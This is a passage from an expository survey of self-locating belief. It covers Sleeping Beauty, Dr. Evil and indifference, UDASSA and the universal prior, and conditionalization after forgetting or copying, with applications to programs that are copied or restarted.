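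The Halpern–Tuttle rule leaves her credence in Tails at 0.01, which looks more sensible. But Lewis's view gives an equally strange result in a similar case. Suppose the coin is fair and Beauty again wakes 9,900 times after Tails. On waking, she gives Heads 1/2 and each Tails waking 1/19,800. If she then learns that this is her first waking, her credence in Heads rises to 9,900/9,901, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. The Elga rule gives 1/2 at that point, and its strange result comes earlier, when she wakes. Double halfers avoid both results, but they still need to explain why Beauty may learn which waking this is without conditionalizing on it.

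Repeating the experiment would not settle the matter, because the frequency of Tails depends on whether we count experiments or wakings. If researchers run Halpern's extreme case 10,000 times, they can expect about 9,900 Heads experiments with one waking each and 100 Tails experiments with 9,900 wakings each. Tails then accounts for 1% of the experiments but about 99% of the wakings (990,000 of 999,900).

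Halpern concludes that the frequencies support either rule, depending on whether a "trial" is a whole experiment or a single waking. The choice of trial makes no difference in a synchronous system with one agent, but it matters for a program that an operator restarts or copies. If the operator checks the accuracy of the program's logged credences, a program that follows the Elga rule will look well calibrated when he scores every session, and one that follows the Halpern–Tuttle rule will when he scores each experiment once. The same ambiguity affects bets, since a bookmaker can pay out at every waking or once per experiment.

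Bostrom tentatively suggests following the rule that maximizes the expected fraction of observer-moments that are right. This seems to favour counting wakings, but he notes that calculating an expected fraction requires credences in the possible worlds, and those credences may depend on which rule one has already adopted.

### Dr. Evil and the principle of indifference

Elga and Lewis disagree about how much credence to give Heads, but agree that Monday and Tuesday should get equal credence after Tails. Both versions of the rules in the table above make the same assumption. Elga defended it in *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004). In the paper's example, Dr. Evil is about to attack the Earth when he receives a credible message that someone has made a duplicate of him with exactly the same experiences. The duplicate will suffer unless he surrenders. Dr. Evil can't be sure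 he isn't the duplicate, and if he gives the two possibilities equal credence, he has a strong reason to surrender.

Elga's principle is that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence". Two centered worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and their marked individuals have indistinguishable experiences. The principle therefore applies to T1 and T2 but not to H1 and T1.

In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) sets out Elga's two-scenario argument for the principle. In the first scenario, Al and his duplicate, Dup, fall asleep, someone tosses a coin that lands Heads with probability 0.1, and both of them wake. In the second, only one of them wakes, and he learns that either the coin landed Heads and he is Al, or it landed Tails and he is Dup. Elga argues that the one who wakes should have credence 0.1 in Heads, since his only evidence about the coin is its known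 bias.

Elga then carries this figure back to the first scenario. Let a be the sleeper's credence on waking there that he is Al, and suppose it is independent of the coin. His credence is 0.1a in "Heads and I am Al" and 0.9(1 − a) in "Tails and I am Dup". Given that one of these is true, the probability of Heads should be 0.1:

0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)) = 0.1

The only solution is a = 1/2. If he were instead 0.9 confident that he was Al, the same calculation would give Heads a probability of 1/2, although the coin lands Heads only one time in ten.

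Adlam accepts the figure of 0.1 in the second scenario but denies that it applies to the first. In the second scenario, the two remaining possibilities belong to different possible worlds, and the coin toss determines which is actual. In the first, Al and Dup are both awake in the same world whichever way the coin lands. She argues that a conditional probability need not equal the credence an agent should have after learning the condition. Halpern makes the same distinction in his objection to Elga's step about Monday. Anyone who uses this reply needs some other account of how an agent should respond to evidence about which instance it is.

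In *Should We Respond to Evil with Indifference?* (2005), Weatherson argued that the principle confuses uncertainty with risk. Someone who knows that a coin is fair faces a risk with a known probability of 1/2. Someone who has no idea whether he is Dr. Evil or the duplicate has no such probability, and it isn't obvious that he should act as though he did. Weatherson also argued that indifference principles fail in some paradoxical cases. If there are infinitely many duplicates, for example, equal credences in being each one can't sum to 1.

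### Leaving single points without a probability

Halpern and Tuttle's original rule does not use the indifference principle. It assigns a probability to the set of all points on a run but not to each point separately. In Sleeping Beauty with a fair coin, {H1} has probability 1/2, and so does {T1, T2}, but T1 and T2 have no probabilities of their own. Halpern's reason is that nothing in the problem specifies how likely Monday is compared with Tuesday.

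As a result, Beauty has no credence that it is Monday, and so no conditional probability of Heads given Monday. Lewis's figure of 2/3 therefore doesn't arise. If we instead allow every possible split, T1 may have any credence from 0 to 1/2, and the probability of Heads given Monday may be anything from 1/2 to 1.

This caution is less useful to a program that has to predict its own inputs. Such a program needs a credence about which machine it is on, and Halpern and Tuttle's original rule provides none. The rule is enough for a program that only needs to estimate how the coin landed.

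### Adlam's case against any correct division

Adlam goes further than Weatherson and argues that no division of credence among instances in a single world is rationally compelling. She calls self-locating uncertainty superficial if the possibilities belong to different possible worlds. For example, a person who wakes without an alarm may not know the time, but biological processes determined when she woke, and each time she might have woken belongs to a different possible world. Adlam calls the uncertainty pure if all the possibilities belong to the same world, as they do for Dr. Evil and his duplicate.

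In a non-technical summary in *Questioning Self-Location* (2026), Adlam asks the reader to imagine going to sleep and being replaced by seven duplicates, each with hair dyed a different colour of the rainbow. Each duplicate wakes and bets on her hair colour before seeing it. To maximize their total winnings, the duplicates should bet as if each colour had probability 1/7. But suppose the red-haired duplicate will die too soon to enjoy her winnings. The duplicates may then prefer to benefit only the other six, in which case they should bet as if red had probability 0 and each other colour 1/6.

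More generally, suppose the duplicates give weight cᵢ to the winnings of duplicate i. The credences that best serve this aim are pᵢ = cᵢ / Σ cⱼ. These credences only reflect how much the duplicates care about each other, and no experiment could show that they are wrong. By contrast, a gambler betting on an ordinary coin may decide that he wants to win as much money as possible, but he still has to find out how often the coin lands Heads.

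Adlam argues that even if credences should aim at truth, whatever the agent cares about, we must still decide whose true beliefs to count, and that this decision fixes the credences in the same way. She thinks the principle of indifference cannot settle whose beliefs to count, because its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide the outcomes of a die roll into "one" and "not one", the principle gives each a probability of 1/2. We can correct this by studying the die and how people throw it. But no process drops a person into one duplicate and not another, so there is nothing to study. Some proposals divide credence unequally, for example by giving more to instances with shorter descriptions.

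The philosopher David Builes defends equal division by arguing that unequal division leads to a strange disagreement. If you think you are probably the first duplicate, the other duplicate, who has the same evidence, also thinks it is probably the first, so one of you favours a falsehood. Adlam replies that this shows a mistake only if there is a uniquely rational credence, which she denies. Her reply seems fair, since equal credences wouldn't give the duplicates a more accurate view of who they are.

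Adlam also considers an objection that Kelvin McQueen suggested. Suppose you could be any of 1,000 observers with the same experiences. If none of them is a simulation, you can be certain that you aren't one. If exactly one is, it seems you should be almost certain that you aren't that one. Adlam replies that certainty in the first case can rest on a claim about the world, namely that experiences like yours are incompatible with being a simulation. That claim is false if even one simulation has those experiences, so certainty in the first case doesn't require near-certainty in the second.

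The reply is consistent, but it has the awkward consequence that a program that knows 999 of its 1,000 instances are on machine A could be confident that it is on machine B without being irrational. In practice, an operator can rule this out by specifying an aim. If he wants as few instances as possible to be wrong about their location, every instance should guess A. If he scores their stated credences and weights each instance equally, the best credence in A is 0.999. Adlam's argument allows both conclusions, but on her view they follow from the operator's decision to count every instance equally.

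## Weighting instances by the length of their description

The Halpern–Tuttle and Elga rules both count instances. Another approach gives more credence to instances with shorter descriptions, where each description is a computer program and its length is measured in bits. Two instances in the same world can then get very different credences even if their memories are identical.

### The universal prior

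A universal machine is a computer that can run any program when given the right string of bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine print x and stop. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million tosses of a fair coin almost always have a complexity of about a million bits, because the program has to contain the results. A string can also look random and still have low complexity. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, gives the example of the binary digits of π, which look like coin tosses although a short program computes them.

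Now feed the machine random bits, one fair coin toss at a time. The universal prior of x is the probability that the machine prints x. No valid program may be the beginning of another, so the machine knows where each one ends. The coin produces any particular program of ℓ bits with probability 2^−ℓ, which gives

m(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over every program p that prints x.

The shortest program for x, which is K(x) bits long, contributes 2^−K(x) to m(x). The coding theorem shows that the longer programs raise the total by at most a constant factor, the same for every string, so m(x) is roughly 2^−K(x). Each extra bit in K(x) halves this weight, and ten extra bits divide it by about a thousand. Ray Solomonoff introduced a prior of this kind in the 1960s to predict sequences, and AIXI uses one to predict its next input.

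Hutter derives the halving from the assumption that all programs are equally likely, so a preference for simplicity doesn't have to be added separately. Suppose every 20-bit input has the same probability, and the machine ignores any bits that follow a complete program. A 10-bit program then begins 2^10, or 1,024, of the possible inputs, and a 13-bit program begins 2^7, or 128, so the shorter program is eight times as likely to run.

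### UDASSA

UDASSA applies the universal prior directly to observer-moments. The name combines "universal distribution", another term for the universal prior, with "absolute self-selection assumption". *Summary of UDASSA* explains that this assumption is a version of SSA that puts every observer-moment in the reference class. We write each observer-moment as a string x, which for a program could be the contents of its memory. The observer-moment's weight in the random selection is the probability that a random program prints x.

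According to *UDASSA*, a page of notes on Issa Rice's wiki, Wei Dai first proposed the idea in the late 1990s on the everything-list, a mailing list about theories in which everything possible exists. Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, stated it for the list in a form that later discussions still use. The AI researcher Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011, and credited Dai once he learned of Dai's work. By then Dai had given it up in favour of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy without first estimating which instance it is.

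A program that stored an 8-gigabyte memory image in full would be about 64 billion bits long. Finney strongly suspects that most of the weight comes from much shorter programs with two parts. One part computes a universe, and the other finds the observer in it and prints the observer's state. If describing the world takes W bits and locating the observer takes L bits, the weight is about 2^−(W + L). A centered hypothesis with W = 103 and L = 5 therefore gets four times the credence of one with W = 100 and L = 10, although its world is more complicated.

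Two identical instances of an agent correspond to the same string x, so m(x) alone does not determine how likely an instance is to be on machine A. *UDASSA* raises this difficulty about Sleeping Beauty, whose three possible wakings are all the same observer-moment. We can get around it by sorting the programs that print x according to where they copy it from. The credence in "I am on A" is then the weight of the programs that copy x from A, divided by the weight of all the programs that print x. This covers only the present moment. Dai has pointed out that UDASSA gives no distribution over future experiences, which Markus Müller's "algorithmic idealism" takes as its starting point.

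### What it costs to tell copies apart

Suppose a locator needs L bits to find the program in a world with one instance. In a world with N instances, it also has to specify which one. Choosing among N items takes log₂ N bits, so each instance has the weight

2^−(L + log₂ N) = 2^−L / N.

The N instances have a total weight of 2^−L, the same as the single instance had. With 1,024 copies, each address is 10 bits longer, so each copy has 1/1,024 of that weight.

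Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher thinks a universe is a trillion times as likely if it contains a trillion times as many copies of him. The LessWrong post *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* defends him, but reports that readers of an earlier post preferred the universal prior, which makes such a universe only a few times as likely. Under that prior, picking out one copy among a trillion takes about 40 extra bits, which lowers each copy's weight by a factor of about a trillion and cancels the advantage of their number.

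UDASSA agrees with the Halpern–Tuttle rule if the locator searches the world for matching instances and picks one from a list, as the calculation so far assumed. That earlier post, *The Presumptuous Philosopher, self-locating information, and Solomonoff induction*, also considers a locator that gives coordinates in space and time, whose length doesn't depend on how many copies exist. If a data centre has 2^40 memory slots, every slot has a 40-bit address, so one instance has weight 2^−40 and eight instances have 8 × 2^−40, which matches the Elga rule. If the operator instead builds eight such data centres and puts one instance in each, every address grows to 43 bits and the joint weight is 2^−40 again. With coordinates, the weight therefore depends on the density of copies in the world rather than their number.

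A random program may use either method, so we have to add their weights. Suppose one data centre runs N copies, and picking out one of them takes 30 + log₂ N bits by search or 40 bits by coordinates. The N copies together then get a weight of 2^−30 from search and N × 2^−40 from coordinates. For a few dozen copies, this total stays near the weight of a single instance. At 1,024 copies the two contributions are equal, and at a million the total is almost a thousand times the weight of a single instance.

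Some copies can also be located with shorter instructions than others. "Stop at the first match" is shorter than "read a number and go to that match". Suppose the first instruction takes 30 bits and the second takes 33 bits plus the number. Ignoring coordinates, the first of 1,024 copies then has a weight of about 2^−30, and the other 1,023 together have about 2^−33. The first copy therefore gets a credence of about 8/9. It would still get about 8/9 with a trillion copies, because the combined weight of the others would still be about 2^−33.

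Commenters on *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* noticed that the copy in the centre and the copy numbered 0 are both simple to specify. One also asked about a copy that is known in advance to survive. If an operator plans to delete every other copy, "the one that will be left" may be a short description of it, which would give it a high weight even before the deletion.

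For the Sleeping Beauty problem, the result depends on which addresses are short:

| Rule | H1 | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern–Tuttle rule | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Elga rule | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| UDASSA, one extra bit for each Tails waking | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| UDASSA, equal addresses | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| UDASSA, three extra bits for Tuesday only | 8/17 | 8/17 | 1/17 |

*UDASSA* works out the third and fourth rows but does not settle which is right. *Solomonoff Induction and Sleeping Beauty* reports the same disagreement in terms of SSA and SIA. Its author favoured both the universal prior and SIA, and was surprised that several people had placed the prior closer to SSA. In the last row, Beauty's credence in Heads is about 0.47 when she wakes and exactly 1/2 once she learns that it is Monday.

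The weighting in the last row also violates Elga's principle of indifference. If the original Dr. Evil's address is three bits shorter than his duplicate's, Dr. Evil should be 8/9 confident that he is the original, and he has much less reason to surrender. The duplicate should be just as confident that he himself is the original, and Builes finds this kind of disagreement strange. In the example with 1,024 copies, every copy would think it was probably the first, and 1,023 of them would be wrong.

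Defenders accept this because unequal weights work for infinitely many copies, where equal credences fail. One standard code for whole numbers uses 1 bit for the number 1, 3 bits each for 2 and 3, 5 bits each for 4 to 7, and so on. If the copies have these numbers as addresses, the first gets credence 1/2, the next two get 1/8 each, and the next four get 1/32 each. The group totals are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. This is an advantage, but it gives no reason to prefer unequal credences when there are only two copies.

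### Charging a theory for finding the observer

Hutter instead uses the length of an observer's location description to compare theories of everything. He pictures the universe as a long string of bits, such as a digital film of all of space from the big bang to the big crunch. A theory is a program q that prints the film. A second program, s, locates one observer in the film and prints what that observer sees. Among the pairs that reproduce everything the observer has seen so far, Hutter selects the pair with the smallest Length(q) + Length(s) and uses it to predict what the observer will see next. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) presents this as Hutter's solution to the problem that multiverse theories predict little because they contain so many universes.

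Picking out one observer adds few bits to a description of ordinary physics. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed, so it takes 75 bits to pick out the Sun. It takes 3 more to pick out the Earth among eight planets and 33 to pick out one person among seven billion, or 111 bits in all. He guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics with gravity would take about 20,000 bytes, which is 160,000 bits, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that. A theory that moves us from the centre of the universe to an arbitrary place in it can therefore easily save more bits by simplifying the physics than it adds by specifying our location.

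Specifying the observer's location adds much more length to theories that contain everything. If we write the binary numbers one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on), the resulting string contains every finite string, including a full description of our universe. A very short program can print it. But to predict anything, we also need to know where in the string that description is. Hutter argues that specifying its position amounts to specifying the whole description, and he calls such a theory a theory of nothing.

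A multiverse that runs every possible program does better. The locator must contain the program for our universe, so the total description is longer than the ordinary theory only by the fixed length of the code that runs all the programs. Hutter concludes that this multiverse is nearly as good as whatever theory physicists find, though never better.

His verdict on the string of binary numbers seems too harsh by his own formal criterion. The locator doesn't have to list the film's digits. It could contain the laws of physics, compute the film from them and use the result to find its address. The total would then be only slightly longer than the ordinary theory, because the locator would contain all the physics. The string would still make the theory worse, since it adds bits without contributing anything.

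When Hutter compares theories, a few bits of location hardly matter beside the thousands of bits of physics. But when an instance asks which copy it is, the world is the same for every candidate, so W cancels and the relative weights depend only on the bits of location.

### Why Dai gave it up

*UDT2 and against UD+ASSA* reprints two messages in which Dai explained his change of mind in 2007. In the first, a mad scientist has uploaded you to a computer and throws a fair ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 more copies of you. Every copy must guess whether the die landed on 0, all the copies give the same answer, and the scientist supports your family if the answer is right. There are 91 observer-moments after a 0 and 9 across the other nine outcomes, so if we weight them equally, your credence in 0 should be 0.91. Dai would still answer "no", because his family then gets support in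 nine outcomes out of ten.

A commenter objected that the universal prior would assign 0 a credence of 0.1, since identifying each clone takes extra bits. This is right if the locator picks from a list, and the credence then happens to match the sensible answer. But Dai's argument doesn't depend on that figure. The scientist could put the 91 copies at places with short addresses, which would raise the credence in 0 without changing how often the family gets support. Dai concluded that an agent should weigh the outcomes it can affect, whatever the weight of its own observer-moment.

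Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, questioned the universal prior itself. There are infinitely many universal machines, each with its own prior, and he could not see a reason to choose any particular one. Switching machines changes complexities by at most c bits, and weights by at most a factor of 2^c, where c is the fixed length of a program that translates between the two machines. Finney considers this a point in the prior's favour, because it stays within a constant factor of the alternatives.

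That defence works well for predicting a long sequence, because enough data will outweigh any constant, but it is much weaker for self-location. Identical copies have the same evidence, so that evidence can't correct a bad initial ratio between them. If computer A's address is three bits shorter than computer B's, the instance should have credence 8/9 that it is on A. If a different universal machine reverses the lengths, the credence is 1/9, and universality gives no reason to prefer one universal machine to the other. A defender can recommend a simple, natural universal machine, but description lengths in two reasonable programming languages may easily differ by far more than three bits.

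Dai preferred to give up the search for an objective weighting and treat the weights as a measure of how much an agent cares about each outcome. The choice of machine then becomes part of the agent's values. This is close to Adlam's later argument that duplicates' credences about who they are reflect whose winnings they care about.

He also objected that the universal prior gives no weight to worlds that no program can compute, although computation covers only a small part of mathematics. He worried that an AI built on UDASSA would never accept a non-computable phenomenon, whatever evidence it saw. Bruno Marchal replied on the list that even a simple system of arithmetic can prove that non-computable things exist. This does not seem to address the worry, because a machine can prove that theorem and still give zero prior probability to living in a world that contains such things.

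### Whether two-part programs dominate

The formula 2^−(W + L) depends on Finney's conjecture that the shortest programs first compute a world and then locate an observer in it. He argues that a program that stored the observer's state directly would need far more bits. This is a good argument against such programs, but it doesn't rule out other kinds. The shortest program might mix the two tasks so thoroughly that no bits are used only for the location. It might also use the same bits twice, for example to encode the laws of physics and then as an address, in which case the observer at that address would have a very short description.

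A defender can reply that physics plus an address explains our experience better than any other proposal, and that induction should converge on the best explanation. This makes it plausible that the best programs compute a world, but it doesn't justify holding W fixed and comparing copies by L alone, as every calculation above did.

It is also unclear why a random selection should produce an observer at all. Finney acknowledges that the theory seems to suggest you might be a table, or the number 3, which has a very short program. He sets such cases aside by considering only objects similar to us in nature and complexity. A software agent that knows its own memory contents doesn't need this restriction, because it can discard every program that prints something other than those contents.

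### Landmarks, thick wires and encrypted memory

If descriptions use coordinates, an instance near an easily described landmark gets more weight than one far away. *UDASSA* points out that a difference of k bits changes the weight by a factor of 2^k, even if both observers feel equally real to themselves. An observer's weight might change as they walk around, and a program's could change when it moves from one server rack to another.

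A program's weight may also depend on the hardware that runs it. Defenders of UDASSA use the example of a computer two atoms thick, which someone splits into two one-atom layers that each run the same program. If we count computers, the split doubles the program's weight, and we have to say when during the split this happens. If we instead weight instances by the length of the coordinates that locate them, the two layers have equally short addresses before and after the split, so the total weight doesn't change.

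But then a program on a two-atom computer has twice the weight of the same program on a one-atom computer. If a program knew that it had one instance on each, it should have credence 2/3 that it was on the two-atom computer. It would also have a reason to accept some loss to avoid being moved to thinner wires, although it could never notice the difference. Some supporters reply that the locator could find the computation at an early moment and follow it from there. Thinning the wires would then add almost nothing to the locator's length, and only a split would require an extra bit, to specify which half to follow. This gives a more sensible answer, but nobody has shown that the shortest locators work this way.

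*UDASSA* applies the theory to fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program on encrypted data without decrypting it. To read the state of an encrypted instance, the locator has to find the key as well as the machine. If finding the key takes 20 more bits, the encrypted instance has about a millionth of the weight of an unencrypted copy. An instance that knew there was one copy of each kind would be almost certain that it was the unencrypted one, though its memory and computation would be the same either way. If someone has destroyed the key, the locator can still recover it from an earlier moment of the computed world, but it needs extra bits to specify that moment.

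### What anyone can calculate

No program can compute K(x) for every string x. To find the shortest program that prints x, we would have to rule out all the shorter ones, and some of those may still be running without our knowing whether they will ever stop.

Finney replies that we can approximate the universal prior in practice. In principle, we can run all programs side by side, a step at a time, and add 2^−ℓ whenever a program of length ℓ prints x. The sum rises towards m(x), but we can't compute how much is still missing. A self-locating credence compares two such sums, one for each candidate instance, so our estimate may rise or fall as the programs run, and we never learn how large the error is. The programs that matter would also have to compute a universe. Even for comparing theories of physics, Hutter gives rough page counts and says that a proper calculation would take a major effort.

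An operator who wants credences he can calculate can replace the universal machine with a fixed code that labels the machines where instances run. If he gives 1,024 machines 10-bit labels, every instance gets credence 1/1,024, as it would under equal division. If he gives the main server a 1-bit label and the other 1,023 machines 11-bit labels, an instance should be about 50% confident that it is on the main server. His choice of labels therefore determines the prior.

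## Updating after memory loss or duplication

An agent's credences should be connected to those it held a moment before. Conditionalization normally provides the connection, but it cannot account for a program that stops being certain where it is because an operator has copied it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Namjoong Kim showed that Richard Jeffrey's variant of conditionalization, which allows for uncertain evidence, fails just as badly for centered hypotheses.

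### Where conditionalization still works

Halpern points out that in a trivial sense, agents in his framework never update by conditionalization. When an agent's local state changes, its new information set shares no points with the old one, so conditioning on the new set is impossible. He therefore considers only facts about the run, which stay true or stay false throughout it. These include how a coin lands but not "it is Monday".

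For these facts, conditionalization works whenever the system is synchronous and the agent has perfect recall. The agent's new credence is its old credence conditional on the runs it still considers possible. Suppose Alice tosses two coins, the first with a 2/3 probability of Heads and the second fair. Bob's credence in two Heads starts at 1/3. After the second toss, he learns the first coin landed Heads, and his credence rises to (1/3)/(2/3), or 1/2.

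Halpern proves that the result also holds in asynchronous systems if the agent has perfect recall and uses the Halpern–Tuttle rule. Under that rule, the agent's credence in a run is the run's prior probability conditional on the set of runs that pass through the information set. With perfect recall, this set can only shrink. Conditioning on a set and then on a subset of it gives the same credences as conditioning on the subset directly. In the two-run model of Sleeping Beauty, both runs are still possible when Beauty wakes, so her credence in Heads stays at 1/2.

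The Elga rule doesn't have this property. It assigns Heads a probability of 1/2 before the experiment and 1/3 on waking, although Beauty hasn't ruled out either run. The drop also happens whichever way the coin lands and whichever day it is.

### The reflection principle

In the general form that Halpern uses, Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle requires an agent's present credence in a claim to lie between the lowest and the highest credence it may have in that claim at a given later time. If the agent will have the same credence whatever it learns, it should have that credence now, a special case that Halpern identifies with Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. The Elga rule violates both principles, because Beauty's credence on Sunday is 1/2 and the only credence she can have on waking is 1/3.

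The Halpern–Tuttle rule satisfies the principle whenever the agent has perfect recall, even without synchrony. Halpern shows that the agent's earlier credences about runs are then a weighted average of the possible later ones. In a synchronous system, each weight is the probability of getting the corresponding evidence. For example, Bob has a 2/3 chance of ending up with credence 1/2 in two Heads and a 1/3 chance of ending up with credence 0, which averages to the 1/3 he started with. In an asynchronous system, the weights may not be the probabilities of getting the evidence.

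*Superconditioning* (2024) shows that, for a fixed set of claims about the world, even a richer model with hidden evidence can't turn Beauty's drop from 1/2 to 1/3 on waking into ordinary conditionalization. The paper extends a result of Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell to show that a shift from one prior to a set of possible posteriors is conditionalization in some larger space exactly when a generalized reflection principle holds. A single drop from 1/2 to 1/3 could come from evidence that Beauty might not have received. But if 1/3 is her only possible waking credence, the principle fails, because no average of her possible waking credences gives 1/2.

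A defender of the Elga rule can reply that the principle suits agents who learn only about the world, whereas Beauty's position in the world has also changed. The reply is fair, but the defender still has to explain how Sunday's credences should lead to Monday's.

### Forgetting, and memories that may be false

Forgetting is the simplest case in which conditionalization fails. An agent tosses a fair coin, sees it land Heads, and later forgets the result while still knowing the time and that there was a toss. Its credence in Heads goes from 1 to 1/2, which conditionalization cannot produce. Reflection also fails, because an agent that knows it will forget expects to have a credence of 1/2 later but should keep its present credence of 1.

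In *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection* (2003), Frank Arntzenius describes a traveller who loses a certainty without forgetting anything. The guardians of Shangri-La toss a fair coin to decide whether he travels by the mountains (Heads) or by the sea (Tails). If he comes by the sea, they replace his memories at the gate with memories of a mountain journey. Otherwise, they leave his memory alone.

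Suppose the coin lands Heads. On the mountain path, the traveller is certain of it. Once inside, he remembers the mountains, but he would have the same memories if he had come by the sea. Arntzenius concludes that the traveller's credence in Heads should now be 1/2, although his memory is accurate and nobody has tampered with it.

The traveller has the same local state inside Shangri-La in both runs, but he reaches it through different local states. He therefore lacks perfect recall by Halpern's definition, even in the run where he forgets nothing. The system can still be synchronous, since he may have a working watch.

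The size of the drop in credence depends on what might have happened if the coin had landed Tails. If the guardians replaced a sea traveller's memories with a probability of only 0.2, a traveller who remembered the mountains should have credence 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 5/6, in Heads. A program faces the same problem if someone may have edited its session log. Its confidence in an entry should depend on how likely it would be to find that entry if the recorded event had never happened.

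Schwarz's blog page *Posts on: Self Location* describes a variation in which the traveller can choose, while still on the mountain path, how his credence will change at the gate. He wants it to be as accurate as possible about the path he took, and he is certain of the mountains, so it seems he should plan to stay certain. But someone who programs the traveller before the coin toss has to plan for both paths. If the guardians replace credences along with memories, a program that keeps whatever credence it finds in memory will be certain of the mountains on both paths, and wrong half the time. A rule that can use only the traveller's state inside the gate does better by assigning 1/2 to the mountains.

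### The prisoner with two clocks

Arntzenius also discusses a prisoner who has two clocks and loses no memories. Clock B is an hour ahead of clock A, and either may be right. The coin may land Heads or Tails, so there are four equally likely runs. The light goes out at midnight only if the coin landed Heads. When the true time is 11:30, the light is on in all four runs, and the prisoner's credences are as follows.

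| Right clock | Coin | Readings of A and B | Credence in Heads | Credence that B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Heads or Tails | 11:30, 12:30 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B | Heads or Tails | 10:30, 11:30 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the first row, the light rules out the run in which B is right and the coin landed Heads, leaving three runs. Halpern's text gives 2/3 here, but his list of runs gives 1/3. In the second row, neither clock has reached midnight, so all four runs remain.

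At the start of the evening, the prisoner can work out that his credence in Heads at 11:30 will be 1/3 or 1/2, with equal probability. His expected later credence is therefore 5/12, but his present credence is 1/2. Arntzenius finds a stranger result in the last column. Given that the prisoner will have credence 1/3 at 11:30 that clock B is right, the probability that it is right is 0, because he will have that credence only if clock A is right. So it seems that he should distrust his later credence, even though he will reach it by sound reasoning.

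Halpern replies that asynchrony is the cause. The prisoner should trust any later credence that he can identify when he has it, but he can't tell when it is 11:30. Halpern says that *Stopping to Reflect* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2004) makes essentially the same point. He adds that his general form of reflection still holds, because 1/2 lies within the range from 1/3 to 1/2. But the weights are 0 for the first row and 1 for the second, so they don't represent how likely the prisoner is to be in each position.

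To support his diagnosis, Halpern changes the story so that the prisoner knows that clock A is right, and the light follows the jailer's clock, which agrees with either A or B. The prisoner can now tell when it is 11:30. The light is still on at that time with probability 3/4, and his credence in Heads is then 1/3. If the light is off, his credence is 1. His expected credence is therefore 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1, or 1/2.

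The same calculation works for the original prisoner if he asks what he will believe when clock A reads 11:30, whatever the true time is. This makes Halpern's diagnosis convincing. A program with an unreliable clock can therefore rely on what it will believe when its own clock reads 11:30, but not on what it will believe when the host's clock does.

### Supposing that it is Monday and learning it

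Another way to misapply conditionalization is to condition on the wrong claim. In Halpern's four-run model of Sleeping Beauty, she has an even chance of finding out the day. The probability of Heads is 2/3 given that it is Monday, but 1/2 once she learns that it is Monday.

If Beauty wakes without finding out, the Halpern–Tuttle rule gives these credences:

- 1/3 that it is Monday and the coin landed Heads
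- 1/6 that it is Monday and the coin landed Tails
- 1/2 that it is Tuesday, and so Tails. Of this, 1/6 is for the run in which she is never told the day and 1/3 for the run in which she knew it on Monday and has since forgotten.

The 2/3 comes from the first two credences, which are in the ratio 2 to 1, and it doesn't conflict with the 1/2. If she learns that it is Monday, she is in one of the two runs in which she is told. When she woke without being told, she had ruled out that it was Monday in either of those runs. Conditionalization gives the right answer if she starts from her credences before the experiment and conditions on the fact that she is told on Monday what day it is. That is a fact about the run, and it is equally likely given Heads or Tails.

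Under the Elga rule, the two figures are the same. Each of the four waking points has credence 1/4, so her credence in Heads is 1/2 both conditional on its being Monday and after she learns that it is Monday. Halpern's distinction therefore shows that someone who uses the Halpern–Tuttle rule need not accept Elga's argument for 1/3, but it doesn't show that Elga's own credences are inconsistent.

### Copying causes a failure of its own

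Halpern's results assume that each agent follows a single path through a run, and they fail for copied programs even if every instance knows the time and forgets nothing. *Belief update across fission* (Schwarz, 2015) describes this kind of case. Suppose a device for transferring programs is faulty with probability 1/2. If it works, it moves the program to computer A or computer B with equal probability. If it is faulty, it copies the program to both. The program resumes and then reads a label that identifies its computer.

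When the program resumes, its credence that the machine is faulty is 1/2 under the Halpern–Tuttle rule. If it then reads "A", it can rule out only the run in which a working machine moved it to B. The faulty run has probability 1/2 and the remaining working run has probability 1/4, so its credence in a fault rises to 2/3. Reading "B" would also have raised it to 2/3, so the program knows before reading that its credence will rise.

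Halpern's proof uses the fact that, with one agent and perfect recall, the sets of runs for any two information sets are either disjoint or nested. Here the faulty run is compatible with both labels and each working run with only one, so the two sets overlap but neither contains the other.

Schwarz takes his example from the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, according to which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs on some branch of the universe. If we condition only on the fact that someone observes a given outcome, then any outcome supports the interpretation. Schwarz concludes that an agent must condition on all its evidence, including "I am looking at this outcome", and needs a rule that allows for changes in its position. He asks what update process we would give intelligent amoebae that regularly divide, if we wanted them to make the best use of information they had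 already collected.

### Rules for updating a copied program

We can compare the proposed answers on the parallel version of Sleeping Beauty. Only the Tails run has an instance on machine B, and each instance reads its machine's label after resuming. Schwarz uses a similar case, in which a traveller is teleported to one moon after Heads and two after Tails.

Christopher Meacham (2008) proposed a rule in which the program keeps a set of initial credences, the ones it would have without any evidence, and works out its present credences from these each time rather than from its previous credences.

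1. Discard every world in which no instance has the present evidence.
2. Rescale the initial credences in the remaining worlds to add up to 1.
3. Divide each world's credence among the instances in it that have the evidence.

Both worlds contain an instance that has just resumed, and both contain one that reads "A", so the credence in Heads is 1/2 at each stage, as under the Halpern–Tuttle rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia groups Meacham's rule with Halpern's approach because the crucial step in both concerns credences about the world rather than about one's position in it.

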